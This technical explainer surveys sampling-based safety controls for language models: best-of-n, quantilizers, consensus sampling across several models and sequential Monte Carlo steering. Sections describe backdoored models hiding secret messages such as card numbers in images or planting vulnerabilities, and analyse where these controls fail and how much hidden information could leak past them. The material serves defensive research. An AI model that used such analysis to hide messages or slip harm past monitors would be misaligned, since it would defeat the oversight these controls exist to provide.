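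The cap becomes useless in longer runs. Best-of-2 at each of ten steps allows up to a 1,024-fold increase. Keeping the increase over ten steps below 64-fold would require n to be at most 1.5. These are worst cases, in which the scorer is wrong in the same direction at every step. If each step carries a separate harm that doesn't depend on earlier choices, the expected total rises by a factor of at most n. The danger is harm that takes several unusual steps to complete, and an agent has many chances to complete such a sequence.

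### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) bases a design for AI agents on a cap of this kind. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if that crashes the market. A maximiser looks for the most profitable plan, however strange. A *quantilizer* ranks plans by expected profit and picks one at random from the top fraction q of some trusted distribution, such as the plans that a human might choose.

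Carey (2019) sets out the mathematics in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If p0 is the trusted distribution, a q-quantilizer Q gives every plan a probability of at most p0(x)/q. For any cost c(x) that is never negative, it follows that

Σ Q(x) · c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p0(x) · c(x).

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 thus has at most ten times the expected cost of the trusted distribution, even if the designer does not know what the cost is. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit cost in this way.

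For language models, the trusted distribution can be the base model. The essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model is a natural way to build a quantilizer. Rejection sampling with a yes-or-no filter already builds one, with q equal to the pass rate. When 98% of outputs pass at each step, the cap is only 7.5 after 100 filtered steps.

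A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap as best-of-n but reaches higher scores. Its average output lies at the quantile 1 − 1/(2n) of the base model's scores, compared with 1 − 1/(n + 1) for best-of-n. For n = 10, these are the 95th and the 91st percentile. The quantilizer scores higher because it multiplies the probability of every output in the top tenth by ten, whereas best-of-10 also gives some probability to lower ranks. A program can imitate a quantilizer by drawing 640 samples and returning one of the top 10 at random. An output of probability p appears 640 · p times on average, and the program returns each copy with a probability of at most 1/10, so the cap is 64. This is the same cap as for best-of-64, but the additional samples make the ranking more precise.

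None of this makes a harm the scorer overlooks any rarer. If outputs with that harm get top scores, the program that picks from the top 10 of 640 returns one about as often as best-of-64 does. The guarantee also requires a trusted distribution whose expected harm is already low. MIRI notes in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, where harm can compound as described above.

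Carey adds that the guarantee is useful if the score can omit costs but not large benefits. If it can omit both, rare hidden benefits may offset frequent hidden costs in the trusted distribution, and the distribution's average will look acceptable. Selection may then keep the costs and lose the benefits. When the hidden part of the reward has no limit in either direction, only imitating the trusted distribution without selection has a guarantee.

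Carey tested the idea on three computer games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a simulated hopper for leaning forward, although the real aim was to keep moving. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers, trained on the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the maximisers in all three games. But a quantilizer clearly outperformed plain imitation of all the demonstrations only in the hopper game. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied.

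### Harm that no inspection can find

Each of these caps is a multiple of the base model's own rate of overlooked harm, so they offer little protection if someone has tampered with the model to make it cause such harm often. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) consider harm that no scorer could recognise, such as a secret message that a model hides in an ordinary-looking image or a vulnerability it plants in a long program. For some ways of hiding messages, there are proofs that no efficient test can tell the altered outputs from normal ones.

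Their method compares several models instead of inspecting the output. A model that hides a credit card number in an image gives that particular image a much higher probability than an ordinary model would. Suppose there are k models, of which at least s are safe, though nobody knows which. Consensus sampling then works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
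2. Compute the probability of y under every model.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If y fails, start again. After R failed rounds, abstain.

With three models and s = 2, if the models give an output probabilities of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, the ratio is 0.009/0.010, so the program accepts it 90% of the time. If one model gives an output a probability of 0.5 and the other two each give it 0.00001, the program accepts it about once in 17,000 times. A single model can make an output a likely candidate, but it can't make the program likely to accept it.

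The safety proof is short. Write f(y) for the average probability of y over all k models and g(y) for the average of the s smallest. In each round, the program draws y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y), so it returns y with probability g(y). The s smallest numbers cannot have a higher average than the numbers from any other s models, including the s safest. Adding up over all the unsafe outputs, the chance of returning one in a single round is therefore at most the average risk of the safest s models. Over R rounds, it is at most R times that:

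P(unsafe output) ≤ R · (average risk of the safest s models).

If two of three models each produce an unsafe output once in a million runs, ten rounds of consensus sampling return one at most once in 100,000 runs, even if the third model is always unsafe. Picking one of the three models at random would return an unsafe output a third of the time. The proof holds for every possible set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to define harm in advance.

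R plays the same role here as n in best-of-n. Kalai and colleagues prove that the unsafe models have no more influence than someone who sees R outputs from the safe models and may choose one or none. With R = 4, there are five possible choices, so the choice can convey at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of a secret.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling with the image generator Janus-Pro-7B. Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each of its images. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 altered images they generated. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an altered image. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. Kalai and colleagues call this a sanity check, and the test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model and the altered source gave its own image a probability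 of one.

### When the models disagree

The chance that consensus sampling abstains after R rounds is (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the sum of g(y) over all outputs. Z is large when the models give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Suppose two of three models are safe and their overlap, the sum over all outputs of the smaller of their two probabilities, is 0.2. Then Z is at least 0.1, and the chance of abstaining after ten rounds is up to 35%. Getting this below 1% may take 44 rounds, which also raises the risk bound to 44 times the safe models' average risk. Kalai and colleagues proved that no other rule can abstain less without raising the risk bound, or lower the bound without abstaining more. Any rule that never abstains and differs from theirs must return some output more often, and the s models that give that output the lowest probabilities may be the safe ones.

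Overlap is hardest to obtain in long free text, because two harmless models may prefer different punctuation or phrasing, and small differences multiply over hundreds of tokens. If overlap shrank by 2% with each token, it would be about 0.00004 after 500 tokens. Actual models may overlap more, since both will tend to continue in the style of the text so far. But in earlier experiments, Vyas, Kakade and Barak found little overlap even between models trained in the same way. Overlap is easier to obtain for yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. Kalai and colleagues also suggest steering several large models towards the output distribution of one small, trusted model, but they leave this to future work.

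The method needs the exact probability of any candidate under every model, which many commercial services do not provide. For reasoning models, the probability of an answer is a sum over all the chains of reasoning that could have led to it, which nobody can compute. Comparing complete trajectories avoids this sum but reduces overlap even further.

Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat safety training, also work on many models, which may then agree on a harmful answer. Requiring agreement is more promising against hidden backdoors, because an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. It also lowers quality, because the program cannot distinguish an excellent answer that only one model could have written from a malicious one, and will usually reject it. The risk bound applies only to a single prompt, so leaked information can accumulate over repeated use.

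### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant, reliable consensus sampling, that always returns an answer. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected candidates. If all R are rejected, it shortlists up to s candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each one, it adds up the probabilities that the models assign to it, leaving out the s smallest. It then returns the candidate with the largest sum.

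The risk bound gains a second term:

P(unsafe output) ≤ R · μ + (1 − Z)^R · ρ,

where μ is the average risk of the safe models and ρ is the chance that this last step returns something unsafe. The paper assumes that most of the models are safe and treats the second term as negligible, because (1 − Z)^R shrinks exponentially as R grows. That is true if Z stays well above zero. But if Z is 0.001 and R is 10, 99% of answers come from the last step, and the bound says almost nothing about them.

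In the paper's own simulations, the term was far from negligible. They used probabilities based on Qwen models' answers to harmful requests and altered some of them to represent unsafe models. The paper counts an answer as safe if it came from a safe model, whatever it contains. Subtracting the reported safe answers and abstentions from 100% gives the share from unsafe models:

| Setting | Consensus sampling: safe / unsafe / abstained | Reliable variant: safe / unsafe |
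|---|---|---|
| Minority of unsafe models | 20.4% / 7.8% / 71.8% | 82.9% / 17.1% |
| Half of the models unsafe | 15.8% / 11.7% / 72.5% | 81.5% / 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5% / 15.6% / 83.0% | 67.9% / 32.1% |

The paper reports a large gain in safety because it counts abstentions as failures. The variant is much more useful, and a larger share of its answers comes from safe models. But it also returns an unsafe model's output about twice as often as the original in two of the three settings, so it is less safe there if abstaining is harmless. Since both methods run the same R rounds, an abstention rate of 72% also means the variant would have to use its last step about 72% of the time.

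That last step has a weakness when R is no larger than s, because the shortlist then includes every rejected candidate. If an unsafe model puts all its probability on one output, that output gets the largest sum, and the program returns it if it is among the candidates. In the image test with R = 2, both rounds would fail about 25% of the time, and in eight out of nine of those cases, at least one of the two rejected images would be altered. The variant would therefore return an image with a hidden card number in about 22% of runs, while the original method would almost always abstain or return an ordinary image.

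The paper also describes a version that learns from feedback. When someone later finds an answer to be unsafe, the program finds the model that gave that answer the highest probability and excludes it from similar tasks. In simulations, this version identified unsafe models with about 90% accuracy. The method requires someone to recognise the harm eventually, which is not possible for a hidden message that no test can detect.

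## How does sequential Monte Carlo steer an unfinished trajectory?

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) selects among N unfinished trajectories, called particles, after each step. A step can be a token, a sentence, a block of text or an agent's action. SMC scores each particle with a twist function ψ, which estimates the potential φ of the finished trajectory.

### The algorithm

Let xₜ be a particle's text after t steps, with x₀ for the prompt alone and x for the finished trajectory. In the simplest version, the base model writes all of the text:

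1. Extend each of the N particles by one step drawn from the base model.
2. Give each particle the weight ψ(xₜ) / ψ(xₜ₋₁), which is its new twist value divided by its previous one.
3. Resample: draw N particles from the current ones, with replacement, in proportion to weight. The program may draw a particle several times or not at all.
4. Return to step 1. After the last extension, use φ(x) in place of the new twist value, and return one particle picked in proportion to weight.

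The division in step 2 keeps the program from counting the same evidence twice. Earlier resampling has already favoured particles with high values, so only the change since then should affect the weight. A particle whose value stays at 0.9 gets a weight of 1, while one whose value rises from 0.3 to 0.6 gets a weight of 2. The second particle is still riskier, but it gets the larger weight because earlier resampling left fewer particles like it.

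Zhao and colleagues derive the ratio from importance weights. After t steps, the particles should follow a distribution proportional to p0(xₜ) · ψ(xₜ), and the ratio corrects for moving from one of these distributions to the next. If the new text comes from some other distribution q, the weight also includes the factor p0/q for that step. Some programs, such as the one in *Sampling for Quality* (2026), resample only when the weights become too uneven, and multiply successive weights until then.

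### What the twist should estimate

The best possible twist is the expected final potential, given the text so far:

ψ*(xₜ) = the average of φ(x) over all the ways the base model might finish xₜ.

If φ is 1 for harmless trajectories and 0 for harmful ones, ψ*(xₜ) is the probability that the base model will finish the text harmlessly. For the prompt alone, ψ* equals Z.

In the earlier example, sentences A and B are equally common openings. A leads to a harmless ending 90% of the time, and B does so 10% of the time. The prompt has value 0.5, so particles that open with A get weight 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and those that open with B get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. After resampling, about 90% of particles open with A, which matches their share under the target distribution σ.

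The ideal value of a text is also the average of the ideal values one step later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. A particle's value can rise or fall, but its expected change under the base model is zero, so the weights average 1.

Computing ψ* is infeasible for realistic text, so developers write an approximation by hand or train one. To steer text towards a particular grammatical construction, *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) suggests a twist that rewards partial sentences containing words typical of it. A better approximation makes the weights less variable but leaves the target unchanged.

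### One step with four particles

Suppose four particles each have the value 0.8, meaning an estimated 80% chance of a harmless ending. The base model adds a sentence to each, and the twist function gives the new texts values of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. Dividing each new value by 0.8 gives that particle's weight, and dividing each weight by the sum of the weights, 4, gives the probability of picking that particle in a single draw.

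| Particle | New value | Weight | Normalised weight | Chance of no copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 1.19 | 0.297 | 24% |
| Second | 0.95 | 1.19 | 0.297 | 24% |
| Third | 0.90 | 1.13 | 0.281 | 27% |
| Fourth | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 59% |

The program makes four draws, so the riskiest particle leaves no copy with probability (1 − 0.125)⁴ = 0.59. Resampling raises the average value of the particles from 0.80 to 0.87 in expectation, but each of the two best particles disappears about a quarter of the time.

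Best-of-n applied at this point would always keep one of the two particles at 0.95 and discard the rest. SMC keeps half a copy of the risky branch on average, which is the right number for sampling from σ. The base model would still finish that branch harmlessly 40% of the time, half the average for the four particles, and those harmless endings belong in the target. Zhao and colleagues note that always taking the highest-valued continuation does not sample from σ, even if the twist is perfect.

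Thinning also limits how much a particle can gain from one overrated step. If a particle's value was 0.8 and the twist function wrongly gives its new text the maximum value of 1, its weight is 1/0.8 = 1.25, so it gets 1.25 times as many copies on average as a particle that stayed at 0.8. Always choosing the particle with the highest value would select the overrated one every time.

Sequential Monte Carlo also gives a step that the scorer underrates some chance of being kept. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) shows a case from mathematics in which a scorer rated the first step of a correct solution below the first step of a wrong one. Beam search, which keeps only the highest-scoring partial texts, would have discarded the correct solution.

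### Why a wrong twist leaves the target unchanged

If a particle is never resampled, the product of its weights doesn't depend on the intermediate twist values. For example, a particle might have twist values of 0.8 at the start, then 0.4, then 0.9, and end as a finished text with φ = 1. Its weights are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, then 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, then 1/0.9 = 1.11, and their product is φ(x)/ψ(x₀) = 1/0.8 = 1.25. The 0.4 and 0.9 cancel because each appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator.

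Resampling gives each text an expected number of copies proportional to its weight, so the cancellation still holds on average. If the twist function underrates a harmless text by half, the text gets half as many copies as it should, on average. Each surviving copy then gets twice the weight at the next step, because its denominator is half as large. This can't correct a run where no copy survives, but across many runs the survivors' extra weight makes up for the lost copies.

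The program can estimate Z by multiplying the starting value by the average weight at each step:

Ẑ = ψ(x₀) · (average weight at step 1) · (average weight at step 2) · …

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove by induction over the steps that, for every finished trajectory x,

average of [Ẑ · (share of the final weight on x)] = p0(x) · φ(x).

The average is over repeated runs of the whole algorithm. The shares add up to 1 in each run, so summing over all x shows that Ẑ averages exactly Z. The estimate is unbiased for any number of particles, even with a poor twist, because the true φ replaces the twist at the end.

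One condition is that the twist must not be zero for a text that could still end well. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026), which applies SMC to diffusion models, requires every intermediate twist value to be positive. *Grammar Control* allows a zero if every possible completion has zero potential, in which case the program can safely discard the particle. A safety filter that forbids certain openings outright may violate this condition. If some forbidden openings would have led to harmless answers, those answers never appear, and Ẑ is too low on average.

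### Why the samples are still approximate

The returned trajectory may not follow σ even when Ẑ is unbiased. With a single particle, resampling has no effect because there is only one to pick, so the output follows the base model however good the twist and the scorer are. In this case Ẑ equals φ(x), which still averages to Z over many runs.

In the full-server example, the base model deletes the backups in 20% of runs, and the target share is 5.9%. If the program generates N complete plans and picks one with probability proportional to φ, it deletes the backups 20% of the time for N = 1, 10.4% for N = 2, 7.5% for N = 4 and about 6.0% for N = 32. The error comes from unlucky batches. If both of two plans delete the backups, for example, the program has to return one of them. The exact formula above would give such a batch little influence because its Ẑ is low, but a user who runs the program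 once still gets its output.

Golowich and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the output distribution and σ, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, is at most

(average of |Ẑ − Z|) / (2Z).

The output is accurate if Ẑ varies little from run to run. A variant accepts a whole run with a probability that grows with its Ẑ, and otherwise starts again. This removes most of the influence of unlucky batches, but it requires repeating some runs.

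With few particles, a bad twist can make harm much more likely. The agent described earlier causes harm in one run in a million, when it takes three unlikely steps in a row. With unlimited particles and a φ of at most 1, SMC would raise that rate to at most 1/Z per million, whatever the twist. But with eight particles, the twist might score each of the three steps far above the alternatives. If any particles then take the first step, their copies fill the population, and the same can happen at the second and third steps. If the harm scorer also misses the harm, the rate is about 460 per million, the same as for choosing the best of eight candidates at every step. If the scorer detects it, every particle ends with a weight of zero, and the program has to refuse or start again.

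### When selecting early saves work

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and each step independently has a 10% chance of going wrong. Then about 12% (0.9²⁰) of complete runs stay harmless, so rejection sampling on whole runs needs about 8.2 runs on average, or 164 steps. If the program instead checks every step and redraws only the faulty ones, it draws about 22 steps on average (20/0.9).

Stopping each run at its first mistake and starting over takes about 72 steps on average, so more than half of the saving comes from not finishing runs that have already failed. The rest comes from keeping the good steps before the mistake.

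SMC also keeps the good steps. With four particles, it generates 80 steps in total, the same as best-of-4. Best-of-4 produces no harmless run 60% of the time, while SMC fails only if all four particles go wrong at the same step, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per step and about 0.2% over the task. If only one output is needed, redrawing faulty steps takes even less computation, because it extends only one trajectory.

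These figures are so favourable because they assume that the check detects a wrong step as soon as it occurs. If harm becomes apparent only at the end, the twist gives every particle a weight of 1 until the last step, and SMC does no better than best-of-n. It may do slightly worse, because drawing particles at random replaces some of them with copies of others. Real tasks lie between these extremes. A plan to copy a company's files could lead to a harmless backup or a harmful leak, and how much SMC helps depends on how well the twist predicts which will follow.

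The example also assumes that the risks are independent, so every trajectory without a mistake has the same prospects. Otherwise, a program that redraws only the visibly faulty steps samples from the wrong distribution, as it does with sentences A and B. The remedy is to accept each new step with the probability

ψ(xₜ) / (η · ψ(xₜ₋₁)),

where η is at least as large as any ratio of successive values. For sentences A and B, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, so with η = 1.8 the program always accepts A and accepts B one time in nine. Of the accepted openings, 90% are then A. It needs 1.8 draws on average for this step.

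If the twist is perfect, this method samples exactly from σ with only one trajectory, but otherwise errors can accumulate. Golowich and colleagues cite a result by Rohatgi and co-authors that the sampling error can grow like ε · √T over T steps even when the twist values are within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth. With an error of 10% per value, the sampling error could become substantial after about 100 steps. When a later value reveals an earlier mistake, SMC can replace the particle with a copy of another, which is impossible with a single trajectory.

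### Letting the twist choose the next token

So far, the base model has proposed every step, and the twist has only influenced which proposals survive. The twist can also change the proposals themselves. Zhao and colleagues show that the weights vary least if the program draws the next token s with a probability proportional to

p0(s | text so far) · ψ(text so far + s).

Suppose a text has the value 0.8 and only three tokens can follow.

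| Next token | Base probability | Twist value | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 78.75% |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 20% |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.25% |

The products add up to 0.80, and dividing each by this sum gives the new probabilities. The risky third token's probability falls from 10% to 1.25%. The particle's weight is the sum of the products divided by the old value, here 0.80/0.80 = 1, and is the same whichever token the program draws. With an ideal twist, the weight is 1 at every step, so no particle needs to be dropped, and even a single particle would sample exactly from σ. If the twist is imperfect, the weights differ between particles, and resampling corrects for the errors.

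The program multiplies the base model's probability for each token in the vocabulary by a twist value for that token, and it needs both numbers for every token to make the products sum to one. Running a separate classifier 50,000 times per step would be far too slow, so Zhao and colleagues build the twist function so that a single pass through a neural network gives the values for all next tokens. Computing the true φ may require a separate reward model, so they propose the last token using an approximation of φ and then correct the weight with the true φ.

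Many commercial services return only text, or the probabilities of a few top tokens, so their customers cannot use such proposals. The simple version of SMC only requires a program that can continue a given text, because the base model proposes each step, so p0 and q are equal and cancel. Step-by-step rejection with the acceptance rule above can draw steps from the twist-guided distribution without access to any probabilities. Golowich and colleagues use it to advance the particles in a variant of SMC. This requires extra draws, on average η of them per accepted step if the twist is accurate.

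Twist-guided proposals can greatly reduce the number of particles needed when the target is rare. Zhao and colleagues tested this by looking for stories from a small story model that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Ordinary rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of draws to find one. They judged each method by whether its upper and lower estimates of log Z met, since a small gap means that the samples are close to the target. Drawing complete stories from the base model and weighting them at the end usually produced no qualifying story. SMC with the base model's proposals and a trained twist closed the gap only with many particles. Twist-guided proposals closed it with orders of magnitude fewer. Resampling then made little difference, because the proposals already used the twist's information.

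### Comparisons with best-of-n

The direct comparisons between SMC and best-of-n measured answer correctness or sampling accuracy, not output safety.

Earlier papers had reported higher average accuracy for SMC than for best-of-n, but an average can hide problems on which a method does worse. Golowich and colleagues therefore ran each method 100 times on every problem in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, using a small Qwen2.5 model with N = 32. The twist was a process reward model trained to judge partial solutions in mathematics. Both methods returned the candidate with the highest final score, so the SMC runs ended with a best-of-n choice among the particles. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems. The results were similar on problems from AIME, a harder competition.

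The two methods generate about the same amount of text for equal N, but SMC needs many more scorer calls, which used the most compute in this experiment. To limit these calls, the program resampled only after each block of 64 tokens on MATH500 and 128 on AIME. Even so, a 2,048-token solution in 64-token blocks takes 32 scorer calls, compared with one for best-of-n. The scorer was also unreliable on text that stopped mid-sentence or mid-formula, so the program cut each block back to the last natural break, and a harm scorer might need a similar adjustment.

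Golowich and colleagues tested sampling accuracy on a task with a known target. The base distribution was a small Qwen3 model answering one prompt, such as a request for a short story, and the target was the same model answering a different prompt. The potential φ was the ratio of a text's probabilities under the two prompts. The ideal twist for an unfinished text is the same ratio, so a program can compute it exactly. They then distorted the twist so that it steered the early steps towards a third prompt, and reduced the distortion gradually to zero by the end.

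Across 50 sets of prompts and 2 to 128 particles, SMC consistently had lower sampling error than best-of-n. It also had lower error than using the twist to choose tokens without resampling, and its error fell as the number of particles increased. The comparison with best-of-n is somewhat one-sided, because best-of-n selects the highest ratio and is not designed to reproduce the target distribution. The measure of error was also lenient. It compared the average log-probabilities of the sampled tokens with those of real target samples, because even in this simple task there were too few particles to match the target distribution closely.

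In a related test in which only the accuracy of the twist varied, sampling error rose with the twist's error, with a correlation of 0.81. Golowich and colleagues also sharpened the scorer's outputs by different amounts on ten of the mathematics problems. There, sharper scores often moved the particles further from the correct target but raised the share of correct answers. The researchers suspect that sharp scores remove wrong solutions more thoroughly but also remove some correct ones, which doesn't matter when any correct answer will do. A safety control that only has to find one harmless answer might benefit in the same way, but one meant to preserve the model's usual range of harmless answers would not.

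Puri and colleagues had earlier reported larger average gains. Their method, which they call particle filtering, differs slightly from the algorithm above. It resamples in proportion to the exponential of a score and does not divide by the previous value, so a high early score can count again at later steps, and the particles do not follow σ. The table shows the percentage of MATH500 problems each method solved with a budget of 32 generations per problem.

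| Model | Single answer | Best-of-n | Beam search | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.4 | 67.8 | 76.2 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 81.8 | 83.0 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 82.6 | 86.9 | 87.7 |

Best-of-n solved 1, 4 and 5 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 with these models, and particle filtering solved 6, 7 and 10. With a Llama model, particle filtering also did better on questions about company finances (70.3% against 68.0%) and on chemistry problems (84.2% against 80.9%).

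Beam search also achieved much of the improvement on MATH500. For the first model, it scored 8.4 percentage points above best-of-n, while particle filtering scored 11.5 points above. Selecting during generation seems to matter more here than whether the selection is random, although particle filtering, which selects randomly, scored higher than beam search for all three models.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the earlier paper, repeated the comparison with the same scorer on 128 problems from each of four benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH500, particle filtering solved 60.2% of the problems and best-of-n solved 57.8%, a gap of 2.3 points instead of the earlier 11.5. A stricter answer-checking program may partly explain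 why the gap was smaller. Across two models and four benchmarks, particle filtering was ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, by at most three problems out of 128, and behind by two problems in the other.

Giannone and colleagues attribute the lost potential to overconfident early scores. The scorer often rated the first part of a solution much higher than its real chance of ending correctly. The program then filled the population with copies of a few high-scoring partial solutions and dropped others that would have led to correct answers.

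## Why do the particles become copies of a few, and what helps?

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) can lose variety in two ways. In weight degeneracy, one or a few particles carry nearly all the weight, so most of the computation goes into trajectories that barely affect the result. Resampling fixes this by replacing low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones. But repeated copying leads to loss of ancestry, in which all the particles are continuations of the same early text. Giannone and colleagues call this particle impoverishment.

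### Effective sample size

Weights become uneven because they multiply. Suppose each step multiplies a particle's weight by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, and the program never resamples. After 20 steps, a large population is worth only about 1% of its nominal size. This figure comes from the effective sample size,

ESS = 1 / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the share of the total weight that particle i holds. If k particles hold equal shares and the rest hold nothing, the ESS is k. If one of eight particles holds 90% of the weight and the other seven divide the remaining 10% equally, the squares add up to 0.811 and the ESS is 1.2. The eight particles then represent the target little better than a single one would.

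If the program resamples these eight particles by independent draws, the heavy one gets 7.2 copies on average. The new particles all have equal weight, so the ESS returns to 8, although on average only 1.8 of the original particles have any copies. As Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keep the Lineages Alive*, the ESS depends only on the weights, and the same weights can occur with any number of distinct ancestors.

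### How ancestry disappears

A lineage is all the particles that descend from one initial particle. Resampling with independent draws destroys lineages even when all the particles have equal weight. With 32 such particles, each has a (1 − 1/32)³², or 36%, chance of getting no copy, so only about 20 lineages survive the first resampling.

We can estimate how long the remaining openings last by tracing the current particles back through the run. With N equally weighted particles, any two have the same parent with probability 1/N. While k lines of descent remain, k(k − 1)/2 pairs could merge, and the next merger takes about 2N/(k(k − 1)) steps. Summing from k = 2 to k = N gives 2(N − 1), so with 32 particles it takes about 62 steps on average until all of them descend from one opening. A 2,048-token answer with resampling every 64 tokens has 32 steps, after which two or three of the original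 openings remain. Unequal weights usually make the loss faster.

Ahmadi and colleagues measured this loss of diversity in diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text several positions at a time. They generated 256 tokens in blocks of 32, weighted each particle by the model's own confidence, and resampled only at the end of each block. On GSM8K math problems, an average of 5.2 of 16 lineages survived with LLaDA-1.5 and 1.1 with Dream-7B. Dream-7B's 16 particles ended as 1.2 distinct texts on average.

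Resampling can leave a safety control with only one or two early plans to choose from, however many particles the program runs. Suppose 10% of a model's opening plans lead to harm, and nothing reveals which until the text is complete. Best-of-32 gives the harm scorer 32 independent plans, and the chance that all are harmful is negligible. If SMC has resampled until one lineage is left, the scorer gets 32 versions of a single plan. That plan is harmful in 10% of runs, and the program then has to refuse or start again. If two lineages survive, both plans are harmful in 1% of runs. One unnecessary round of resampling does little damage, but dozens can remove nearly all the alternatives.

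### Resampling less often and less randomly

The remedy that takes the least computation is to resample only when the ESS falls below a threshold, usually N/2. In the earlier example of four particles with twist values of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the ESS is 3.7, which is above the threshold of 2. The program would therefore keep all four and carry their unequal weights into the next step, but it would use as much computation to extend the riskiest particle as to extend each of the others. When the weights are equal, the program never resamples, so it avoids the needless losses described above. But Ahmadi and colleagues already used this threshold in the runs that lost most of their lineages, so it is not enough when the weights become uneven.

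Another remedy is to make the draws less random. Systematic resampling lines the particles up on a scale from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its share of the weight. It uses one random number to place N evenly spaced pointers on the scale, then copies the particle under each pointer. A particle with an expected 1.19 copies gets either one or two. In the four-particle example, the three good particles therefore always survive, whereas independent draws lose each of them about a quarter of the time. The fourth has an expected half a copy, so it disappears half of the time. Systematic resampling adds almost no computation, but it can still drop a particle with less than 1/N of the weight.

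Resampling also does not have to make the weights equal. A method called Chopthin leaves particles of moderate weight alone and splits heavy ones into lighter copies. It removes light ones at random and raises the weight of those it keeps, so that every lineage has the right weight on average. The largest weight it returns is at most 5.8 times the smallest, which guarantees an ESS of at least N/2. Ahmadi and colleagues combine it with a floor, which raises any weight below 1/N of the largest to that level before resampling. They tested the combinations on GSM8K with LLaDA-1.5 and 16 particles:

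| Resampling method | Surviving lineages | Distinct texts | Problems with a correct particle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 5.2 | 7.8 | 90.8% |
| Independent draws, floor | 6.3 | 8.8 | 92.5% |
| Systematic | 6.2 | 8.4 | 90.8% |
| Systematic, floor | 7.6 | 9.5 | 93.6% |
| Chopthin | 7.5 | 9.7 | 92.9% |
| Chopthin, floor | 10.0 | 11.3 | 94.2% |

Systematic resampling saved one lineage on average but solved no more problems. For Dream-7B, whose weights were more extreme, Chopthin alone barely helped, but adding the floor raised the number of surviving lineages from 1.1 to 4.4.

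A sampler can have a correct particle in its population and still return a wrong answer. Chopthin with the floor raised accuracy by 0.8 to 18.3 percentage points across two models and four benchmarks when the model's own confidence supplied the weights and a separate reward model picked the final answer. When a process reward model supplied the weights, which is closer to how a harm control would work, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 1.2.

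The floor also changes the target distribution, because it raises some particles' weights above their computed values. In a harm control, the lightest particles are those that the twist function rates as most dangerous. Keeping them is useful if the twist function has misjudged them, but otherwise it risks harmful output, which makes checking the finished text more important. A program could correct for the floor by multiplying each survivor's later weight by its original weight divided by its raised weight, but this would bring back some of the imbalance.

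### Entropic Particle Filtering

Giannone and colleagues designed Entropic Particle Filtering for scorers that are too confident about the early part of a solution. It flattens the weights when variety drops, a technique known as tempering. In the first half of a run, whenever the ESS is at most half of N, the program raises each particle's score to the power β before resampling, where

1/β = (N / ESS) · (1 − t/T).

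Here t is the current step and T the total number of steps, and the program keeps 1/β at 1 or above. If one of the eight particles has 90% of the weight a tenth of the way through a run, N/ESS is 6.5, so 1/β is 5.8. The heavy particle's score is 63 times that of each of the others, and raising the scores to the power β reduces this ratio to about 2. Its share of the weight falls from 90% to 22.5%. The program then uses systematic resampling, which always gives the heavy particle at least one copy and usually two.

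An optional addition, Look-ahead Modulation, extends each particle by one step, scores the result, multiplies the particle's weight by that score, and then discards the extra step. This helps only if a bad choice becomes visible one step later.

The main test used the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over five runs and over populations of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Each year has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

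| Model and year of AIME | Best-of-n | Particle filtering | Entropic | Entropic with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2024 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 11.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2025 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2024 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 21.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2025 | 15.8 | 19.8 | 25.1 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2024 | 6.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 13.5 |
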